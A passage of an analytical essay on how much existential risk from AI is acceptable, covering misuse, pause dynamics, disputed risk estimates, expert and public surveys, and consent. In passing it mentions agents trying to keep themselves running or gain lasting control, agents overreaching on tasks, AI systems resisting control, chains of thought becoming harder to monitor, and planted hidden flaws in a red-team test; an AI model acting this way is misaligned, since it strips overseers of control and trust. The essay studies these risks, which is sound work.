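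Deliberate misuse adds to the danger. OpenAI says that Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. India's cybersecurity agency has found criminals using publicly available AI tools to greatly shorten the time between breaking in and doing damage, which used to be several days. Defenders have these abilities too. Before OpenAI resumed training on October 1, it used agents to attack its own defences. They found flaws that it then fixed, and another in a widely used compression program. Cyberattacks alone seem unlikely to end civilisation, but they could help someone steal a powerful AI or disable the systems people would need in an emergency.

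Biological misuse could affect the hazard more, because engineered pandemics dominate Ord's estimates for dangers other than AI. In June 2026, Anthropic judged in "System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5" that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" but hadn't crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Much less is known about how much AI helps beginners, and the only randomised laboratory trial used models from mid-2025.

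If AI doubled Ord's pandemic risk, the three hazards would total about 0.07% a year, and Binder's limit would rise from 0.35% to about 0.7%. If AI multiplied the pandemic risk by ten, the limit would be about 3.3%, provided the new system would prevent pandemics.

### How long one company can wait

Much of the danger from weaker AI depends on who has it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that the best downloadable models trail the leading models by about four months. A company that stops on its own can therefore expect a model comparable to its current one to be available for download fairly soon, and users can often remove a downloaded model's safeguards.

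Four months of ordinary safety work would lower a 20% launch risk only to 19.3% if progress cuts the risk by 10% a year. At 70% a year, the rate Bostrom assumes for the first few months after AGI, the risk would fall to about 13%. Even a laboratory that gave all its computing power to safety, and was as productive as Gan assumes, would only lower it to about 8% in that time.

The lag is an average over general abilities, so it could be longer for the skills that matter most. An open model might write software as well as the leading model from last spring and still be much worse at biology or at running a long research project. Companies also keep some of their best models private, which makes the true lead longer than the public one. But a rival company's closed model may be only weeks behind, and thieves could copy a model before anyone trains an open equivalent.

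Once dangerous systems are widely available, the background hazard could be far higher than any in Ord's list. If the hazard and the rate of safety progress were both 10% a year, Binder's limit would be 50%. That is similar to Yudkowsky's bar, but a company that waits four months to release a slightly safer chatbot doesn't end the danger from the systems already available.

### Chips and algorithms that build up during a pause

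A pause that covers everybody avoids this problem but can create another. Anthropic's quarterly spending on computing and infrastructure rose from $1.39 billion to $5.56 billion in the year to mid-2026, doubling every six months. Gan uses that rate for the growth of computing power, but notes that Anthropic was among the fastest-growing laboratories and that spending isn't the same as chips. At that rate, halving the share of computing power that goes to capability research delays the end of the scenario by 4.1 months, compared with 7.5 months if computing power didn't grow.

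If chip production continued at that pace through a two-year halt, computing power would grow sixteenfold. In Gan's model, research speed rises with the square root of computing power, so the dangerous 18-month stretch would take about six and a half months. Better algorithms could shorten it further. By Scher and colleagues' figure, the computation needed for a given ability falls to a third each year, so each chip would be nine times as useful after two years if research on algorithms continued.

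As in Gan's work on risk ceilings, a shorter period reduces people's exposure to each dangerous system, but it also leaves less time to notice and correct a failure before the next generation arrives. Early accidents with cars and medicines taught people to make them safer. A sudden jump in AI capabilities could leave people without similar early accidents to learn from.

The build-up can therefore cancel part of the safety progress. If safety work cuts the launch risk by 10% a year but the growing stock of chips and ideas raises it by 5%, the risk falls by only about 5% a year, and Binder's limit at a hazard of 0.1% rises from 1% to 2%. Governments could reduce the problem by restricting new data centres, as Davidson prefers, or the equipment for making advanced chips, which only a few companies supply. But a country that cheated would then have less to fear from its rivals' spare computing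 power.

### What each position needs to be true

The next table gives rough values for the two quantities that would make each position reasonable. The values follow from numbers that the position's supporters use, though few state them in this form.

| Position | Safety progress | Danger of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Thirty-year halt by treaty | At least 10% a year throughout | Below about 0.3% a year if launching now carries a 10% risk, or about 10% a year if it carries a 95% risk |
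| Slower development until about 2040 | About 10% a year, to get from a 50% risk to 15% | Below about 1.4% a year |
| Pause of one to six years for people alive today | 25–70% a year for the first 16 months, then 10% or less | About 0.8–2.5% a year, mostly from ordinary deaths |
| Handoff to AI within a few months | Very fast; halving the risk in three months is a rate of 94% a year | Tens of per cent a year once rivals catch up |
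| Pivotal act at a risk just below 50% | Very little before rivals catch up | At least 29% a year for two years |
| Ceiling of three in a million | 10% a year for more than a century, with no stubborn remainder | Below about 0.001% a year, to keep the total risk of the wait near 0.1% |

By most of these estimates, the hazards unrelated to AI are low enough for a thirty-year halt, but by Ord's they exceed the strictest ceiling. The rates of 29% and above depend on forecasts about rivals, and no event in 2026 comes close to confirming or ruling out those rates. The evidence supports the fast rates of safety progress only where researchers already have good tests.

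Researchers could test safety progress directly by freezing a leading model's capabilities, having one team plant hidden flaws of unfamiliar kinds, and recording how many a second team finds each month. Rapid improvement would favour a short pause, while a second team that kept missing most of the flaws would strengthen the case for a long halt and new methods. It would also help to know whether repairs survive further training and carry over to the next model. Chen and colleagues suggest training an AI to predict each generation's new failures from earlier generations, and reliable predictions would suggest that fewer dangers remain unknown. If chains of thought keep getting harder to monitor, a rapid handoff will be harder to defend, even if benchmark scores are good.

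Independent searches for unauthorised activity would help measure the danger of waiting by showing how much the developers' own reviews miss. Incidents in which agents tried to keep themselves running or gain lasting control would be much stronger evidence of a high hazard than more cases of agents overreaching on a task. Laboratory trials with current models could show whether AI helps beginners with the practical steps that now stop most of them. If open models trailed the leading models by two years instead of four months, a careful company could do far more with its lead, but a lag of a few weeks would make waiting alone almost pointless.

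## Whether the risk can be estimated, and who may accept it

A limit on risk is useful only if someone can tell whether a system is above or below it. The limits proposed for AI range from Compton's three in a million to more than 90%, and estimates of the risk also vary widely. Even a reliable estimate wouldn't settle who may accept the risk on everyone else's behalf.

### Why the estimates may be too weak to use

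The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), consider how a forecaster might persuade a sceptic to accept an estimate of the risk. One way is to use records of similar events, as insurers do when they estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of other drivers in the same city. But AI has never caused anything like human extinction. Forecasters have used the extinction of animals, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as comparisons, but these provide little evidence about whether people will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

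A forecaster could also use a tested theory. Scientists can estimate the danger from asteroids because thousands of small impacts show how frequency falls with size, and data from nuclear tests help them work out how large an impact would ruin agriculture worldwide. No comparable theory covers technological progress and politics.

That leaves personal judgment, which people tend to trust if the forecaster has a good record. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that an ordinary record is almost no evidence of skill with rare events. Suppose one forecaster always gives the true probability, and another does the same but gives 1% whenever the true probability is lower. If they answer separate sets of questions, with true probabilities anywhere from 0 to 100%, each must answer on the order of a hundred million questions before the better forecaster has a 95% chance of scoring higher.

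This overstates the difficulty somewhat. If both forecasters answered the same questions, about 100,000 questions would be enough, or about 1,000 if every true probability was below 1%. A tournament on rare events could therefore identify people who habitually overestimate their probability. It still wouldn't show that skill at predicting coups or epidemics carries over to predictions about superintelligence.

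Narayanan and Kapoor also expect the estimates to be too high, because people who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to forecast it. They leave aside the reasons forecasters might underestimate the risk, because they think the burden of proof falls on those who want to restrict other people's freedom. In their view, governments should reject limits on AI development and choose policies that would help even if the risk were negligible.

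### Deciding without a reliable number

A reader of the essay replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary, or that they are likely to increase the risk, as Narayanan and Kapoor claim. The reader thought policies should also help if the risk is high.

Someone who refuses to estimate the risk still has to decide whether to accept it. A regulator who would block a launch at a 5% risk, but allows one because nobody can prove the risk is that high, has in practice treated it as lower than 5%. Narayanan and Kapoor say that a state shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. That principle also rules out a company endangering people's lives on the basis of assurances they can reasonably reject.

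A government can sometimes choose between launching and waiting without knowing the launch risk precisely, though it needs some idea of how dangerous the wait is. Suppose it thinks the launch risk is either 0.4% or 25%. In the main example of Binder's model, waiting ten years lowers the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points if the risk is 0.4%, and raises it by about 15 points if the risk is 25%. Waiting is better unless the government is at least 95% sure of the lower figure. If the background hazard is 2% a year instead of 0.1%, launching now is better in both cases.

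### How far the estimates differ

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 gave forecasters months to argue with one another and paid them for persuading others, but few changed their minds. The AI experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. A quarter of the experts gave at least 12%, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures close to zero.

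AI Impacts, a research project, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It ran the edition now published as AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* in December 2024, but the results came out only in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the researchers' median chance of human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment was 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and their average was 18.3%. The middle half of the answers ran from 1% to 25%, as Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*

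Only about 10% of the researchers AI Impacts invited responded, and researchers at the leading companies are probably under-represented because those companies now publish less. AI Impacts' *FAQ* points out that 95% of the people who started the 2023 survey finished it, so few can have left because they disliked the extinction questions. But this doesn't rule out bias from the people who never started. If the 90% who didn't respond would have given an average estimate of 5%, for example, the average for everyone invited would be about 6% instead of 18%.

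The wording of survey questions is another problem. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports criticism that the survey's extinction question itself encourages alarm. In 2023 AI Impacts asked about such outcomes in four ways, and the median answer was 5% for three versions and 10% for the fourth. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which covers the same survey, found that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

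These answers are fairly consistent, but they may still be poorly thought out. In the December 2024 survey, the researchers estimated an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When AI Impacts asked when people could automate every occupation, the date was 2098. The two questions differ in detail, but hardly enough to explain a 56-year gap.

Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that only 3% of researchers named existential risk as their main worry, compared with 11% who named malicious use. This is compatible with the AI Impacts survey, because a researcher can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more about something she considers far more likely.

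In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put the chance of extinction within the next decade above 10%, Klainerman notes in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). Hinton called 10% "not an unreasonable estimate" but said nobody knows how to estimate the risk, according to IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano warned of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term but gave no number, Chivers reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026).

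At the high end, three mathematics professors at Chalmers University in Gothenburg put the risk by 2050 at 60–80%. They were among 50 Nordic researchers and experts surveyed by a newspaper, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*. Others thought the risk was low, and some thought too little was known to give a number.

The next table compares several of these figures, taken as the risk of launching now, with the 1% limit from Binder's main example and an invented limit of 15%.

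| Who gave the estimate | When | Outcome | Estimate | 1% limit | 15% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | Median 0.38% | Launch | Launch |
| AI experts in the same tournament | 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | Median 3% | Wait | Launch |
| AI researchers | 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | Median 5% | Wait | Launch |
| AI researchers | December 2024 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | Median 10% | Wait | Launch |
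| The same researchers, averaged | December 2024 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | Mean 18.3% | Wait | Wait |
| Chalmers mathematicians | Not stated | Extinction or permanent loss of control by 2050 | 60–80% | Wait | Wait |

Whether a launch meets a 1% risk limit depends on whether the government trusts superforecasters or AI experts. If the limit is 15%, the result can depend on how the government summarises a single survey. The mean is the right summary if every researcher's answer deserves equal weight, because each added percentage point of risk lowers the chance of surviving a launch by the same amount. But a minority of very high answers pulls the mean up.

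These figures cover everything that might happen over decades, including safety measures that people haven't taken yet, so none of them is strictly a launch risk. One of Hanania's readers suspected that some optimistic forecasters expect governments to ban or curb the technology. A forecaster who gives 10% might think that a reckless launch would carry a 50% risk but has only a 20% chance of happening. It would be a mistake to cite her 10% as a reason to allow that launch.

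### Counting the ways to survive

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne try to make such judgments more explicit. They list four ways humanity could survive for the next few thousand years. Scientific obstacles could stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, or humanity could ban the necessary research. If AI does become extremely powerful, its goals might keep it from destroying humanity, or people might reliably detect and disable the systems that would.

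Humanity is destroyed only if all four routes fail. A forecaster can estimate the probability of this by multiplying the chance that the first fails by the chance that each of the others fails given that the earlier ones have. If each route has a 50% chance of working, the chance of destruction is 6.25%. At 10% each it is about 66%, and at 90% it is 0.01%. Small disagreements compound, since lowering each chance of success from 90% to 80% makes destruction sixteen times as likely.

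Cappelen and his two co-authors think each route to avoiding catastrophe faces serious difficulties. Heavy investment and rapid progress make it less likely that a scientific obstacle will stop AI development. A ban would need worldwide agreement, even though each country has a reason to carry on. AI systems might come into conflict with people over resources or over attempts to control them. Detecting and disabling dangerous systems would have to work almost perfectly for a very long time, while developers kept adding capabilities that existing safeguards weren't designed for. They conclude that ruling out a significant risk would require unreasonable confidence.

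Narayanan and Kapoor's objection still applies to this method, because all four inputs are personal judgments. Forecasters can also easily overlook how the inputs depend on one another. Suppose the problem is equally likely to be easy, in which case each route has a 90% chance of working, or hard, in which case each has a 10% chance. The first route then has a 50% chance overall, but the chance that all four fail is about 33%. That is more than five times the 6.25% a forecaster would get by still giving each later route a 50% chance after the earlier ones had failed.

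Listing the routes does help to separate the overall danger from the risk of a launch. Once a laboratory has an extremely powerful system ready, two of the routes, scientific obstacles and a research ban, have already failed. The forecaster who gave every route 50% should then put the risk at 25% rather than 6.25%, which moves it from below Bostrom's 19% limit to above it.

### What risk models can do so far

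Engineers have long analyzed large failures by breaking them down into smaller ones. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published a study that estimated the chance of a reactor disaster from the chances that the reactor's parts would fail. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) drew on a workshop of 22 experts to ask how far this approach can work for AI.

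Risk estimation works best for cyberattacks, because security researchers have a detailed catalogue of the steps attackers take, and a modeller can estimate how much AI helps with each one. Records of past incidents provide some data, though they rarely show what AI contributed. Nobody has an equivalent catalogue for biological weapons or loss of control, and loss of control also lacks historical precedents.

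Tests of AI show whether a system can do something, but not how often people will use that ability to cause harm. Experts have to estimate that themselves. Modellers then usually treat the steps of an attack as independent, although an AI that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. An attack with five steps, each with a 50% chance of success, has about a 3% chance of succeeding if the steps are independent, but could have a 50% chance if one underlying skill decides all of them.

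Modellers usually check a risk model by comparing its predictions with what happened, but they can't do this for catastrophes that haven't occurred. They can still test how much the answer changes when they vary an uncertain input, or whether models with different assumptions agree. Jackson and colleagues think agreement about which safety measure helps most may matter more than agreement about the exact risk. The forecasting tournament shows that people can rank risks the same way without agreeing on their size. Specialists and superforecasters gave widely different estimates, but both rated extinction from AI as more likely than extinction from nuclear war or engineered pathogens.

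Models that cover only some routes to disaster tend to give a minimum estimate of the total risk. A regulator with a 1% limit could use a minimum of 2% to block a launch, but couldn't use a minimum of 0.3% to approve one. For now, risk models are therefore better at showing that a system is too dangerous than that it is safe enough.

AI might supply some of the missing expert judgments with little effort, but it would then be helping to assess the risk from systems like itself. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models from 33 developers the AI Impacts question. Their median answer was 10.0%, the same as the researchers', and 90% of their answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. Kauk thinks the models were probably reproducing published surveys and other training data, so their agreement is not independent evidence.

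### Who gains and who bears the risk

The people who decide on a launch are likely to gain wealth, power and early access to new medicine from it. Bostrom's 97% limit for launching now rather than never assumes that a person is certain to benefit if the launch succeeds. For someone who would otherwise live 40 more years and has only a 1% chance of receiving the longer life, the limit is about 25%.

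The limit on acceptable risk also depends heavily on age and health. In Bostrom's model, with safety progress of 10% a year, the limit is about 48% for a person with a 10% yearly chance of dying but only about 1% for someone with a 0.2% chance. If the median voter's chance was 0.2%, a majority would reject any launch with a risk above about 1%, even though a planner using everyone's real death rate would accept about 6%.

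People wouldn't vote only in their own interest. Some would want an earlier launch for a sick parent, and Bostrom's argument about the worse off could persuade others. A vote also wouldn't reflect how much each person had at stake, since a dying patient who would gain enormously from a launch would count the same as a healthy person who could easily wait.

Future people can't vote or consent. If a failed launch caused extinction, they would never exist, so on the person-affecting view they have no claim. If the failure instead led to a permanent dictatorship, real people would later suffer under it. Ord's budget of risk for the whole future gives the present generation another reason for restraint, since accepting a 10% risk would use up about as much as his example allows for all of history.

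### Does the public have to agree?

Nobody can opt out of a superintelligence that might kill everyone, unlike Bostrom's heart patient, who can refuse the operation. If everyone died, nobody could compensate the victims or vote out the government responsible, as voters eventually can when they dislike a war or a new power station. These are good reasons to ask people beforehand, as Haggstrom and the Statement on Superintelligence propose.

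One objection to requiring everyone's consent is that governments constantly impose risks on people who haven't agreed to them, such as by building roads, licensing chemical plants and keeping nuclear weapons. If everyone had to agree to every risk, a single person could block almost anything. Waiting would need unanimous consent too, because some people who haven't agreed to the delay will die of diseases that a successful launch of transformative AI might have cured.

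This is a strong objection to requiring everyone's consent, but it doesn't follow that a company may decide alone. Governments usually impose risks under laws that courts can enforce, and sometimes after a public inquiry like the one into Sizewell B. Even an elected government represents only its own country. About 4% of humanity lives in the United States, so an American referendum would leave the other 96% exposed to the risk without a vote. An agreement among many countries would have a better claim to represent the people at risk, though some of the governments signing it would be unelected.

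Narayanan and Kapoor insist that public decisions also require someone to explain the estimate. If a company tells voters that the risk is 1%, the voters need to know who calculated that figure, which dangers it leaves out, and what will happen if they refuse to accept the risk. Without that information, their votes would mostly reflect how much they trust the company.

### What people say they would accept

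SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes an October 2025 poll of 1,770 American adults that YouGov conducted for Yahoo News. In it, 53% said AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, and 63% said people were somewhat or very likely to lose control of AI. But YouGov did not ask what risk people would accept. Someone who thinks AI will probably destroy humanity presumably wants to stop it, but may think that nobody can.

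A survey of national security professionals comes closer to measuring acceptable risk. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), most respondents thought the chance of a catastrophe caused by AI had reached or passed the level they would tolerate to lead the world in AI. The Future of Life Institute supported the survey, and respondents included former senior officials and retired military officers. The survey had only 111 respondents, as Mauro notes in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and they don't represent the public. The result is still striking because national security professionals have strong reasons to care about staying ahead of China.

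AI researchers were more divided in December 2024. When AI Impacts asked what pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. Yet 51% put the chance of extinction or a similar outcome at 10% or more. If the same people answered both questions, at least 17% saw a risk that high and still didn't choose a slower pace. They may have thought the benefits were worth the risk, or that going slower wouldn't make AI safer.

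Opinion may have shifted since then. In November 2026 Sandle reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The survey question was about policy, not optimism, so opinion may have changed less than the result suggests.

Experts also can't assume that the public shares their optimism. Portfolio cites a 2025 Pew Research Center survey in which 56% of AI experts but only 17% of American adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years. People who expect little benefit from AI have less reason to accept its risks.

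A more useful poll would describe a particular launch, who would benefit from it, and the likely consequences of waiting. Pollsters could present different groups of respondents with different risks, such as 0.1%, 1% and 10%, to find the level at which majority support disappears. Asking the same questions in several countries would show whether the other people endangered by the launch accept the same level of risk as Americans.
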